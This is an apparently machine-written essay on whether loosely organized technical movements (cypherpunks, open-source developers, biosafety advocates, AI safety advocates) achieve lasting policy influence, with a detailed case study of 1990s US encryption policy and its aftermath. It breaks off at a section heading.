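# Whether loosely organized technical movements can achieve lasting policy influence

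## What a diffuse technical movement is and how lasting influence can be judged

Since the 1970s, several loose communities of technically skilled people have tried to change public policy on the technology they knew best. Programmers fought government limits on encryption. Software developers defended the right to share code. Biologists argued over which experiments were too dangerous to run without outside review, and people worried about artificial intelligence pressed governments and companies to guard against catastrophe. None of these communities had a leader or a voting process that could bind all its members. Some of the policies they wanted became law, some were never close to being adopted, and others were adopted but lasted only a few years. The question is whether groups organized this loosely can have lasting influence on policy, and how to judge whether they have.

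### Four communities

The cypherpunks took their name from a mailing list that started in the San Francisco Bay Area in 1992. Its founders were Eric Hughes, a mathematician, Timothy May, a physicist who had retired young from Intel, and John Gilmore, an early employee of Sun Microsystems. Programmers, cryptographers and a fair number of libertarians joined them. They wanted ordinary people to have strong encryption without needing any government's permission. So they opposed American export controls on encryption software and key escrow, a scheme in which someone holds copies of encryption keys so that the state can decrypt messages when it has legal authority. The list was most active in the 1990s.

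Open-source developers are a much larger group with older origins. Richard Stallman, a programmer at MIT, announced in 1983 that he would write a free operating system. He later devised copyleft, the licence condition that whoever distributes a changed program must pass on the same freedoms. Linus Torvalds released the Linux kernel in 1991, and in 1998 some developers who hoped to win over businesses began to call such software "open source". Volunteers, academics and company employees all write it, and they agree on little outside software. They have mostly wanted legislators to avoid allowing patents on programming ideas or making volunteers liable for code the way manufacturers are liable for their products.

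Among biologists, the movement began in 1974, when Paul Berg and other molecular biologists asked their colleagues to hold off on certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. Scientists met the next year at Asilomar, in California, to work out safety rules. A more divided generation formed after 2011, when news broke that two laboratories had made the H5N1 bird flu virus spread through the air between ferrets. Microbiologists, epidemiologists and security specialists then pressed for independent review of work that might make a pathogen more dangerous. Other equally qualified biologists thought such review would stifle useful science.

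AI safety advocates are the youngest of the four. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, call them "a loose set of communities" and trace one of the first organizations to 2000, when Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute first meant to speed up AI, but in 2005 it turned to the danger that a machine smarter than people might harm or even exterminate them. Its circle overlapped with online "rationalists", who try to reason better, and later with effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good. Company researchers and large donors joined in the 2010s. The movement wanted AI to stay aligned with human goals. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, it shifted much of its effort from technical research to policy.

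### What "diffuse" means

A diffuse technical movement is a set of people linked by technical skill and shared conviction, with no membership body or leadership that can bind them. It may contain tightly run organizations. Stallman's Free Software Foundation has a board and Yudkowsky's institute has a payroll, but neither can bind the developers or AI researchers who work elsewhere. A movement can also stay diffuse as it professionalizes, meaning that paid staff, formal organizations and career paths gradually replace volunteers.

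Unlike a diffuse technical movement, a trade association collects dues from firms that want policies that help their business, and its officers can tell a minister that the members will accept a compromise. Nobody could have promised that for the cypherpunks. Firms appear in this report mainly as industry allies, meaning companies or trade groups with commercial reasons to want the same policy result as the movement.

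Such a movement also differs from a profession. Professions have entry requirements and codes of conduct, but their members need not want the same thing from government. Virologists share a profession, but those who want outside review of risky experiments belong to one movement, and those who organize against such review may belong to another.

A diffuse technical movement differs from a mass movement in size. Campos and Schiff describe AI safety as an elite-led project, closer to the open-source community or the nuclear safety community than to environmentalism. Because its founders framed the danger as a technical problem, ordinary people could do little about it, and had no equivalent of recycling or giving up meat. By contrast, the animal welfare campaigner Henry Spira ran advertisements and demonstrations against companies such as Revlon while staying in contact with their employees.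 He combined an outsider strategy, which seeks influence through public campaigns, protest and elections, with an insider strategy, which relies on advice, staff posts and private access to decision-makers. A movement without a public following has to rely mostly on the insider strategy. Partly for this reason, parts of the AI safety movement have since taken up protest.

Political scientists have a related idea, the epistemic community. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a special issue on expertise and international policy, defined it as a network of professionals with recognized expertise and an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge in their domain. Its members share values, beliefs about causes, standards for judging evidence, and a practical policy aim. In Haas's account, these communities gain power when officials face a problem they do not understand,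 often after a shock has disrupted their routines, and turn to specialists. By explaining the causes, the specialists can change what officials see as their own interests. If some specialists then take posts in ministries and agencies, their influence can outlast the crisis.

The four communities fit this description unevenly. Haas held that members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the debate if anomalies undermined their causal beliefs, whereas an interest group would carry on. The cypherpunks probably would not have withdrawn over a new finding about crime, because they cared about liberty. The Asilomar biologists come closer to Haas's description. Whether AI safety fits it is disputed. Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues at Princeton describe an "AI safety epistemic community" that sustains itself through web forums, career advice, forecasting and prize competitions, and whose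 members have spread through industry, academia and policy organizations. But Campos and Schiff describe a field with no strong agreement on which problems matter most, or on whether companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do more good than harm.

"Diffuse technical movement" is a wider term than "epistemic community" because it requires skill and conviction but no settled body of knowledge. Research on epistemic communities is also a limited guide to programmers. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, complained that most work after Haas had focused narrowly on groups of scientists.

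### Adoption, and the difference between blocking and building

Lasting influence means a policy result that a movement helped cause and that survives a change of government, funder or technology. That gives three tests, and the same three apply to every case:

- **Adoption.** Did a government, company or international body adopt a rule or create an institution, or drop one that it had planned?
- **Counterfactual.** Would the same thing probably have happened without the movement?
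- **Survival.** Is the result still in force, and still doing its job, after a change of government, funder or technology?

Adoption is the easiest sign of influence to check, but people often confuse it with attention. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) treats adoption as successful when officials choose an idea over its competitors and formally make it public policy. Hearings, headlines and open letters don't meet that standard. A 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, signed by Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, among others, drew major news coverage but did not produce a pause. A company's written promise can count as adoption, but it is a weak rule because the company can usually withdraw it on its own.

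A movement can achieve a blocking win, which stops a proposed rule or removes an existing one, or a constructive win, which creates a new rule, budget or institution. Blocking is generally easier because of how legislatures work. The political scientist George Tsebelis, in *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995), defined a veto player as an individual or collective actor whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. He later argued in *Veto Players* that policy becomes more stable as veto players grow more numerous or move further apart in ideology. A bill in the US Congress normally has to pass a committee and a floor vote in each chamber, usually with sixty of the hundred senators willing to end debate, and then avoid or survive a presidential veto.

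Blocking a bill is easier than passing one because opponents need to win only once. If a bill has to clear five stages and has an independent four-in-five chance at each, its chance of becoming law is about 33 per cent. Real stages are not independent, because a bill with strong leadership behind it tends to clear several together, but opponents still have the advantage. Technical people are especially well placed to block bills, since one demonstrated flaw can defeat a proposal, while a sound design still needs somebody to pass it.

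Most bills in Congress fail regardless of who opposes them, which also makes blocking a bill less useful as evidence of a movement's influence. A movement that campaigned against a bill likely to fail anyway can cite the defeat, but may have done nothing to cause it.

### Would it have happened anyway?

Timing complicates the counterfactual test. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a study of American health and transport policy, the political scientist John Kingdon described three largely separate streams. Problems gain and lose officials' attention, specialists slowly develop solutions, and elections, interest groups and the national mood make politicians more or less willing to act. As *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach* (Cairney and Jones, 2016) summarizes his argument, policy changes markedly only when all three streams meet during a brief "window of opportunity".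 Commons Library's *Resources assessing and opening policy windows*, a guide for campaigners, lists things that close the window, including the end of a crisis, a change of key personnel, and the failure of any single proposal to emerge.

Technical movements do most of their work among specialists. Kingdon, in a passage reproduced in the University of Utah's *Garbage Can As a Model of Policy Making*, described researchers, congressional staff and analysts trying out ideas on one another over lunch, in papers and at hearings. He called this "softening up" and thought it often took years. When a scandal or an election then creates an opportunity, officials reach for a proposal that is ready. Kingdon compared the policy entrepreneurs who push ideas through to "surfers waiting for the big wave". A movement may therefore deserve credit for having a workable proposal ready, but not for creating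 the opportunity to use it. Another movement may do everything right and still fail because no opportunity came.

Kingdon's scheme is better for telling such a story than for testing it, because almost any success looks afterwards like streams meeting. Showing that a movement mattered therefore takes other evidence. Cairney and Jones attribute the scheme's popularity partly to its low "barrier to entry", since a researcher can read one book and produce a publishable case study. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, found 3,459 articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited the framework, but only 334 that declared in their abstracts that they applied it.

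Much of the available evidence comes from people with a stake in the answer. Organizations that depend on donations have to show donors results. The pressure is worse under funding dependence, when a movement relies on so few sources of money that losing or offending one would change what it can do. Even funders who want to know their effect struggle to determine it. Campos and Schiff give the example of $30 million that Open Philanthropy, long the main grantmaker in AI safety, gave to OpenAI. People who know the case well disagree about whether the effect was good, bad or close to nil. Critics say the money helped speed up AI, while defenders reply that OpenAI would have raised it elsewhere and that the grant may have given Open Philanthropy some influence over safety.

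Officials and companies also have their own reasons for supporting policies that a movement wants. Haas noted that decision-makers sometimes call in experts to justify a policy they already want, and can point to the experts' advice if the policy fails, so an invitation to testify is poor evidence of influence. Influence is also hard to judge when a movement has industry allies. If programmers and software exporters both fight a rule and the rule is defeated, the exporters' lobbying alone may have been enough.

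Failed movements, such as a mailing list that fizzled out after a year, leave few records, while successful ones have archives, memoirs and historians. These four communities are well known partly because they had some success, so any traits they share may be just as common among forgotten movements. Comparing each movement's victories with its defeats helps a little, since all four have lost some fights and left records of them.

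Haas thought the research method "straightforward but painstaking". The researcher identifies the members and their beliefs, traces what they did and whom they persuaded at each point, works out which credible alternatives their influence ruled out, and then tries to explain the officials' behaviour without reference to the members. Haas also wanted comparisons between countries with and without an active community, and between the years before, during and after its activity. Few cases allow all of this, so researchers can usually reach only a graded judgment: without the movement, the result probably would not have come, would have come later or in a weaker form, or would have come anyway.

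### What happens after the win

Eric Patashnik argues in *Reforms at Risk* (2008) that passing a reform does not ensure that it will last. He opens with the Tax Reform Act of 1986, which closed or narrowed dozens of tax breaks in exchange for lower rates, even though hundreds of lobbyists had tried to kill it. Over the next twenty years, the coalition behind the Act fell apart and politicians of both parties added new tax breaks, which eroded much of the reform without a dramatic repeal. Patashnik therefore considers a reform sustainable only if its structure holds and its principles continue to guide policy when pressure for change arrives.

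Patashnik argues that lasting reforms break up the old arrangement of interests and give new groups a reason to defend the change. In airline deregulation, one of his cases, Congress abolished the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had set fares and routes. That left no agency to run the old system, and airlines rebuilt their businesses around competition. Kelman (2008), in *How to sustain reforms*, concludes from Patashnik's book that reforms are most sustainable when they change institutions or the way policy gets made. Technical movements have trouble applying this lesson because an averted pandemic or a safer AI system benefits the general public, who do not know that they have gained.

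Patashnik and Zelizer, in *The Struggle to Remake Politics* (2013), list the ways newcomers to power undo their predecessors' work. They can repeal a law, cut its funding, or pass another law that makes it ineffective. Preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter, is an example of the last method, and state legislatures have no vote on it. A change of funder can also undo a movement's work by closing an institute that depends on a single donor. So can a change of technology. A rule that applies above a fixed level of computing power, or below a fixed encryption key length, can stop serving its purpose within a few years while remaining in force unchanged.

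How long wins last also affects the comparison between blocking policies and creating them. A defeated bill can come back in the next session, and its opponents have to beat it again, perhaps with fewer allies. A statute is protected by the same veto players that made it hard to pass. *The Contribution of Veto Players to Economic Reform* (2010) supports this with a formal model in which reversals are less likely when there are many veto players. This protection is only partial, and it did not save the Tax Reform Act. It hardly covers executive orders or company promises, which one president or one board can cancel. The constructive wins that come most easily are therefore often the easiest to lose. Many AI rules are also too new to judge, since a law from 2025 may not yet have been tested by a change of government or a new generation of machines.

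## The cypherpunks and American encryption policy, 1992–2000

Before the late 1970s, two people who wanted to write to each other in code first had to find a safe way to share a secret key. An army could send a courier, but strangers on a computer network had no good way to do it. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) traces the argument over the public's right to encryption to 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way around the problem. In their scheme, public-key cryptography, each person has two linked keys and publishes one of them. Anyone can use the published key to scramble a message, but only the holder of the private key can unscramble it, so the two people never need to have met.

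Three mathematicians at MIT, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, turned the idea into a working system called RSA in 1977. In a toy version, the public key is the numbers 33 and 3, and the private key is 33 and 7. To encrypt the number 4, the sender raises it to the power of 3, which gives 64, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 31. The recipient raises 31 to the power of 7, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, the original number. An eavesdropper who can split 33 into 3 × 11 can work out the private key. That is easy for 33, but in the 1990s nobody knew how to do it for a number several hundred digits long. Because the arithmetic is slow, programs usually use it only to agree on a short random "session key", then encrypt the message with a faster, conventional cipher.

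### A mailing list that preferred software to petitions

According to Anderson's *Cypherpunk Ethics*, about twenty computer activists met in a living room near Berkeley in September 1992. The cypherpunk mailing list grew out of that circle. It had no moderator, and over the next six years it carried more than 98,000 messages, most of them from about 200 people. Eric Hughes stated its working principle in *A Cypherpunk's Manifesto* (1993): "Cypherpunks write code." Legislators can repeal a privacy law, but a free program that thousands of people have copied stays in use without their approval, and a ban becomes very hard to enforce if enough people use it. Members therefore worked on software for sending anonymous email and on designs for electronic money.

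The best-known program of this kind, Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), predated the list. Philip Zimmermann, a programmer and anti-nuclear campaigner, released it in 1991 as a free tool for encrypting email and files. Jarvis and Martin write in *A Milestone in Encryption Control* that the threat of legislation led him to release it sooner. In January of that year, Joe Biden, then a senator, had added language to an anti-terrorism bill saying that communications companies should ensure the government could obtain the plain text of messages when the law allowed. The proposal failed, and PGP soon spread around the world.

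The cypherpunks did not follow their principle strictly. When the government announced its own plan for encryption in 1993, they planned a boycott of AT&T, ran media campaigns and worked with new digital rights groups, which were doing the petitioning that the manifesto had left out.

### The Clipper chip

The White House announced that plan, the Clipper chip, on April 16, 1993. Blaze (2011), in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, traces it to a device that AT&T, his employer at the time, had announced in 1992. The device sat between a phone and its handset and encrypted calls with DES, the federal government's standard cipher. Officials worried that criminals would buy it, so the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, hurriedly designed a replacement that police could tap. AT&T agreed to use the new chip, and the government agreed to buy a large number of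 the devices at over $1,000 each.

The formal standard followed in February 1994, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) covered voice, fax and computer data sent over the telephone system. Nobody had to use it, not even federal agencies. An encrypted call went like this:

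1. The two devices agreed on an 80-bit session key for the call.
2. Each chip encrypted the conversation with that key, using Skipjack, a cipher that the NSA had designed and kept secret.
3. The chip encrypted a copy of the session key with its "unit key", which no other chip had. It added its serial number and a checksum, and encrypted the whole bundle with a "family key" that all the chips had in common.
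4. It sent this bundle, called the Law Enforcement Access Field, along with the call. The chip at the other end would not decrypt anything until it had received a field that passed its checks.

Anyone with a chip's unit key could therefore recover the session key of every call made with that chip. To guard against abuse, the government split each unit key into two 80-bit components, one held by NIST and the other by a division of the Treasury. To rebuild the key, a machine compared the components bit by bit, writing 1 where they differed and 0 where they matched, so that 0110 and 1010 would give 1100. One component alone would give a thief or a corrupt official no information about the key.

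In a public question-and-answer document, the Clinton administration (1994) illustrated key escrow with a wiretap on a drug-smuggling ring. The police would first need legal authority for the tap, normally a court order. After recording the encrypted call, they would use the family key to open the access field and read the chip's serial number, then write to both escrow agents. According to the Department of Justice's *Attorney General Makes Key Escrow Encryption Announcements* (1994), the letter had to include the agency and people involved, the source and duration of the authority to tap, and the serial number. A lawyer working on the investigation also had to vouch for the wiretap. The agents would send their components, and a special device would combine them and decrypt the call. When the authorization expired, the device was supposed to stop being able to decrypt that chip's calls.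 NIST estimated that the escrow system would cost $14 million to set up and $16 million a year to run.

Almost nobody outside the government liked the standard, but the government adopted it anyway. Kehl and colleagues count two favourable responses among the 320 that NIST received. Critics asked why criminals would choose a cipher that the police had announced they could read, and why anyone should trust a secret algorithm. NIST answered that Skipjack had to stay secret because otherwise companies could build devices that used the cipher without the escrow. Many respondents also feared that a voluntary standard would lead to a ban on all other encryption. They had some reason to fear this. Jarvis and Martin report that the FBI had argued in a classified 1992 paper for prohibiting encryption that the police could not read. The number of responses overstates how many people had thought about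 the matter independently, because 225 of the 298 from industry and individuals came through the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that had collected them by email.

Three months later Matt Blaze found a flaw in the chip's escrow system. The NSA had given him a card containing a newer version of the chip and had agreed that he could publish whatever he learned. Blaze examined how the chip forced people to send a genuine access field and discovered that the check was weak. With a modest amount of computation, a user could produce a field that the other chip would accept but that contained nothing the police could use. The call would still have Skipjack's full protection. The encryption was as good as promised, and the flaw did not help anyone listen to other people's calls, but it let users defeat the escrow, which was the government's only reason for offering the chip.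 The *New York Times* put the story at the top of its front page. NIST (1994) replied that the technology had met the government's basic design objective and was still the only one of its kind.

Kehl and colleagues call Blaze's paper the "final death blow" to the Clipper chip. Blaze's own view is more modest and probably closer to the truth. He thinks the paper may have sped up the chip's end, but that the chip would have failed anyway because it required special hardware when ordinary software could encrypt messages at almost no cost. Only AT&T ever released a full product based on the chip.

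### Forty bits

Export controls were a more effective instrument for the government than Clipper. American law let anyone make, sell and use strong encryption at home, but it classed encryption products as munitions, and exporters needed a licence from the State Department. In the mid-1990s the department generally refused licences for software with keys longer than 40 bits, with exceptions such as software for financial data. Many companies found it too expensive to maintain two versions of a product, so they sold the weak one to Americans too. Posting a program on the internet counted as exporting it. When Phil Karn, an engineer and cypherpunk, asked about a cryptography textbook in 1994, the State Department told him that he could freely export the book but not a floppy disk containing the source code printed in it.

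A 40-bit key is a string of 40 ones and zeros, so there are 2⁴⁰ possible keys, or about 1.1 trillion. A computer that tries a million keys a second will try them all in just under 13 days, and on average will find the right one in half that time. Each extra bit doubles the search time, so a 128-bit key, which has 88 more bits, takes 2⁸⁸ times as long to search for, or about 10²⁵ years at the same speed. A billion computers, each a million times faster, would still need about 11 billion years.

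| Key length | Where people used it | All keys at 1 million a second | All keys at 90 billion a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | Exported software | 13 days | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | DES | 2,300 years | 9 days |
| 80 bits | Clipper | 38 billion years | 430,000 years |
| 128 bits | Online commerce by 1999 | 10²⁵ years | 10²⁰ years |

The speeds in the table are close to what people achieved at the time. In July 1995 Hal Finney, a member of the cypherpunk list, posted a recording of a session encrypted by the export version of Netscape's browser and challenged others to break it. Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, found the 40-bit key in eight days, after trying about half the possible keys at a little under a million a second. He used some 120 workstations and a few larger machines, most of which would otherwise have been idle. Netscape valued the computing time at about $10,000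 and pointed out that the version it sold in America used 128-bit keys.

Three years later, in July 1998, the Electronic Frontier Foundation unveiled a machine that broke DES. It cost less than $250,000, could test about 90 billion keys a second, and found a 56-bit key in 56 hours. John Gilmore, one of the list's founders, led the project. Mathematicians had argued for twenty years that 56 bits were too few, but officials could always reply that the attack was theoretical. The cypherpunks' preference for building things was effective here because a working machine ruled out that reply. Anyone with the budget of a small company could now do the same, let alone a foreign intelligence service.

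### How the controls came apart

The government tried and failed to stop PGP. In 1993 the Customs Service began investigating whether Zimmermann had exported a munition, because foreigners had copied his program from American sites. A conviction could have meant prison. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without giving a reason. By then the program was available in much of the world, and convicting Zimmermann would not have taken it out of circulation.

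That same year the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, published a study of more than 700 pages that Congress had ordered. Its committee recommended that Americans remain free to make, sell and use any encryption they liked within the United States, and that export controls be relaxed gradually but not abolished. It also concluded that people could debate the subject sensibly without classified information, which undercut officials who had been telling critics that they would think differently if they knew what the agencies knew. Marc Rotenberg, who ran a privacy group in Washington, told Jarvis and Martin that the study carried weight because people saw it as independent. The cypherpunks could never have been seen that way, because many of them openly wanted to weaken the state.

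The administration, meanwhile, kept looking for a form of key escrow that companies would accept. It dropped the requirement for a special chip and proposed that private firms hold the keys. In October 1996 Vice President Al Gore offered to let companies export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to build "key recovery" into later ones. They had to show progress every six months to keep their licences. Eleven companies, including IBM, Apple and RSA, formed an alliance to work on key recovery, and more than fifty eventually joined. In November President Clinton moved commercial encryption off the munitions list and put the Commerce Department in charge of its export.

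In 1997 the United States asked the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, to endorse key escrow. It declined, and in October the European Commission rejected the idea outright. In May of that year, several cryptographers, including Blaze, Diffie, Rivest and Gilmore, had published a paper arguing that a key recovery system on the scale the police wanted would be insecure, expensive and beyond what the field knew how to build. The Center for Democracy and Technology, founded by former Electronic Frontier Foundation staff, had used industry funding to bring them together.

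The constitutional challenge came from Daniel Bernstein, a Berkeley graduate student who wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. The State Department told him he needed a licence. He sued in 1995 with the Electronic Frontier Foundation's backing, arguing that the government may not require a licence to publish. In April 1996 Judge Marilyn Patel held that source code is speech under the First Amendment. In December she ruled that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint, a restriction imposed before publication, partly because it set no deadline for decisions and allowed no review by a court. She reached the same conclusion about the Commerce Department's version in August 1997. A federal appeals panel upheld her two to one in May 1999, but that September the full court withdrew the panel's opinion so that a larger bench could hear the case. The licensing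 rules changed before that hearing, so Bernstein's victories never became settled precedent. Karn had lost his suit over the floppy disk in Washington in 1996, when the judge treated the matter as a political question.

Congress debated encryption at length but passed no law that settled the issue. The most popular bill, the Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) Act, would have relaxed export controls and prohibited mandatory key escrow. Of the 435 House members, 258 sponsored the final version, but it never became law. The movement's only statutory protection came from an earlier compromise. A 1994 law required telephone companies to make their networks tappable, but exempted them from decrypting messages their customers had encrypted unless the company had supplied the encryption and held the key.

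The administration eventually gave way by changing its export regulations. In September 1998 it let companies export 56-bit products without promising key recovery, two months after the Electronic Frontier Foundation had shown that 56-bit keys could be broken. On September 16, 1999, it announced that it would lift nearly all limits on retail products of any key length, and the Commerce Department issued the new rules in January 2000. Companies could now sell encryption to individuals, businesses and other non-government customers almost anywhere. Restrictions remained on sales to countries under sanctions and to foreign governments and armed forces. Programmers could also publish encryption source code freely, which removed the legal doubt that PGP had faced for nine years.

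### What ended key escrow

Every group that opposed the policy can present itself as central to the story. Kehl and colleagues, who worked for a think tank that campaigned for strong encryption, credit a broad coalition and insist that its success was not "a foregone conclusion". Jarvis and Martin, scholars associated with Royal Holloway, University of London, interviewed eleven people from the NSA, the White House, industry, academia and the privacy groups in early 2021 to find out which part of the coalition had mattered. They compared four explanations: the spread of knowledge about cryptography, the court cases, the deadlock in Congress, and industry's fear of losing foreign sales. They conclude that the last was decisive.

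In their account, software companies expected most of their growth to come from abroad, and foreign customers would not buy products to which the American government held a key. If American firms could not sell strong encryption, others would. In 1993 a trade group, the Software Publishers Association, counted 143 foreign encryption products and 133 American ones. Microsoft led the lobbying, largely through trade associations, and it reached people whom privacy campaigners could not. Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the administration's committee on encryption from 1993 to 1997, called industry "the strongest voice and the biggest factor". William Reinsch, the Commerce Department official responsible for export controls, thought there were several causes but said everyone understood that the scheme could not work if the companies did not want it to. In 1997 the OECD and the European Commission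 refused to support the scheme, which ended the last chance of a worldwide system in which American products would face no disadvantage.

The same witnesses gave the cypherpunks' software little credit. McConnell remembered PGP as "background noise". Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist who had publicly defended Clipper, said it had no impact because it was too difficult for most people to use. Even Mitch Kapor, a co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, called it "impossibly difficult to use". Stewart Baker, the NSA's chief lawyer until 1994, said the agency expected small developers to make mistakes it could exploit, and worried instead about large companies putting encryption into products that millions of people would use without noticing. On this evidence, the theory behind "Cypherpunks write code" was half right. The government could not stop the program from spreading, but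 so few people used it that officials could tolerate it.

I would not put too much weight on eleven interviews, however, and nor should anyone else who wants to know what happened after 1997.

 

The witnesses were recalling events more than twenty years old, and several had reasons to remember them in a particular way. Jim Bidzos, who ran RSA's company, believed that his own network of lobbyists had made the difference. None of the list's three founders was among the eleven witnesses. The interviewers also asked each person for "the determinant reason", which invites a single answer even though there may have been several reasons. The two witnesses from the NSA disagreed. Richard George, a technical director there, did not think industry had much influence, and thought the court rulings and public anger over privacy had defeated the policy.

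The choice of end date matters even more. Jarvis and Martin treat key escrow as finished by late 1997, and discount the court cases partly because judges had not yet resolved them. But companies had to promise key recovery to export 56-bit products until September 1998, and the main export limits lasted until January 2000. By then an appeals court had ruled for Bernstein. McConnell said the policy papers he helped send to the president never mentioned the lawsuits as relevant. That is good evidence about the years when he co-chaired the committee, but weak evidence about 1999. The courts may therefore have helped to end the export controls even if they did little to end key escrow.

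The companies also look less like a sufficient cause because their interests differed from the activists'. The companies wanted to sell abroad, and more than fifty of them joined the key recovery alliance when the government offered export licences in return. Some may only have been stalling. Bidzos attacked key recovery in the *New York Times* while his company belonged to the alliance, though he also told Jarvis and Martin that he had never opposed government access in principle. If foreign governments had agreed to a common system, many firms might well have accepted it. The cryptographers and privacy groups had no such commercial reason to compromise, and their 1997 paper made it harder for officials to claim that the technical problems were under control. Baker, who had opposed them, thought that privacy groups could not have won alone but that "Silicon Valley plus the privacy community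 usually wins".

The companies' case rested on the availability of foreign encryption software, and the cypherpunks were responsible for only a small part of that software. PGP was a convenient example of strong encryption that anyone abroad could download. But Diffie and Hellman had published their work on public-key cryptography in 1976, the specification of DES was public, and by June 1999 researchers at George Washington University had found more than 500 foreign companies making or distributing encryption products in nearly 70 countries. Most of those products would have existed without the cypherpunks' mailing list.

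Clipper would probably have failed without the movement, because it was expensive and hardly anyone wanted it. The export limits would probably have ended too, though perhaps later, and perhaps with key recovery as a condition. The movement's influence is clearest in the part of the January 2000 rules that freed published source code. Bernstein, Karn and the programmers who gave their work away had asked for that provision, while Microsoft, which sold finished products and kept its source code private, had little need for it.

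## Whether the freedom to use encryption has held since 2000

The export rules of January 2000 have lasted through five changes of president. Americans may still make and use encryption of any strength, and programmers may still publish its source code. Two days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, Senator Judd Gregg called for government access to encrypted messages, but he dropped the idea within weeks. The rules on source code have also loosened. Since 2021, most people who publish standard encryption code no longer have to email the government about it.

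For about ten years this freedom did little for ordinary users, because companies that could now sell strong encryption mostly didn't switch it on. Privacy International, a London campaign group, recalls in *Fighting the global crypto wars* that it pressed firms to encrypt the connections between users and websites, and was told that this was inefficient and that customers weren't interested. As late as 2010, a free browser add-on called Firesheep let anyone on a café's wireless network take over other customers' Facebook accounts. The group now thinks it should have pushed companies harder instead of concentrating on policy.

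### Encryption by default

Companies adopted encryption faster after 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor for the NSA, gave journalists a large collection of its secret documents. In 2014 Apple began encrypting iPhones in a way that it could not undo. By April 2016 WhatsApp had turned on end-to-end encryption for more than a billion people, so that only the sender's and recipient's devices held the keys. The share of pages loaded over encrypted connections in Google's Chrome browser rose from under half in 2015 to well over 90% by 2020.

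The cypherpunks and their successors wrote some of the code behind the spread of encryption. WhatsApp's encryption came from the makers of Signal, a non-profit messaging app, who had built on a 2004 design by the cypherpunk Ian Goldberg and two colleagues. The Electronic Frontier Foundation helped found Let's Encrypt, which gives websites the certificates they need for encrypted connections for free. Unlike PGP, these later programs reached billions of people because large companies built them into products whose users never had to think about keys. The NSA's chief lawyer had feared this outcome in the 1990s.

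This also made the win much harder to reverse. The lasting reforms Patashnik studied gave new groups a reason to defend them, and banks, shops, hospitals and phone makers now depend on strong encryption. A ban would break their products. Even American security agencies have partly changed their position. In late 2024, after Chinese hackers broke into American telephone companies and reached systems used for wiretaps, federal officials advised people to use encrypted messaging apps.

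### Weakened standards and metadata

The right to use encryption protects people less if someone has secretly weakened the encryption. In September 2013 the *Guardian*, the *New York Times* and ProPublica reported, based on Snowden's documents, that the NSA was spending about $250 million a year on a programme that included covertly influencing the design of commercial products.

The best-documented case concerns random numbers. Programs make session keys from them, so anyone who can predict a program's random numbers can read its messages without breaking the cipher. In 2006 NIST approved a generator called Dual_EC_DRBG, which the NSA had promoted. It uses two published points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, whose points can be added together by a fixed rule. Multiplying a point by a whole number is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the number from the result. In slightly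 simplified form, the generator holds a secret number *s*, outputs *s* × Q as its random number, and uses *s* × P as its next secret.

If whoever picked the points knows a number *d* for which P = *d* × Q, they can multiply one output, *s* × Q, by *d* to get *s* × P, the next secret, and then predict every later number. Microsoft cryptographers Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson pointed this out in 2007, though they could not tell whether anyone had such a *d*. In 2013 the *New York Times* reported that NSA memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness. Reuters then reported that the NSA had paid RSA, a company that had fought the Clipper chip, $10 million to make the generator the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly weakening anything. NIST withdrew its approval of the generator in 2014.

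Independent cryptographers found the flaw within about a year of the standard's approval, but the standard stayed in place for seven more years, until a leak embarrassed its sponsors. Clipper's opponents could fight it because the White House had announced it. Under the settlement of 2000, outsiders had no comparable way to stop a weakness the government would not admit to.

The settlement also did not cover metadata, the record of who contacts whom, when, and from where. Encryption hides what a message contains, but a phone company still needs to know where to send it. The first story from Snowden's documents, in June 2013, revealed a secret court order that made Verizon hand over its customers' call records every day. Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection of American phone records in 2015, and the agency later abandoned the narrower system that replaced it. Phone companies still keep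 these records, and investigators can still demand them.

### Apple and the FBI

In December 2015 a married couple murdered 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered the husband's work iPhone but did not know the passcode. Ten wrong guesses might erase the data, and the phone imposed growing delays between attempts. In February 2016 a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would remove both obstacles and let a computer enter the guesses. At about 80 milliseconds a guess, the computer could have tried all 10,000 possible four-digit passcodes in less than 15 minutes.

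Apple refused, arguing that the government could not force it to write a tool that would endanger its other customers. The legal question was whether a 1789 statute, which lets courts issue orders in support of their jurisdiction, authorized such an order. In a separate case that month, a Brooklyn judge held that it did not. No higher court ruled on the question. The FBI bought a way into the phone from an outside firm and dropped the San Bernardino case in March. A Senate bill to compel such help never got past a draft.

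The government got the data from the phone but lost its best chance of a precedent. The case was unusually favourable to the FBI because the phone's owner, San Bernardino County, had consented to the search. Police forces have since relied heavily on buying or developing tools that exploit flaws in phones. These tools are more expensive than key escrow and harder to use on everybody at once, but they work without anyone agreeing to sell weak encryption.

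### The British order to Apple

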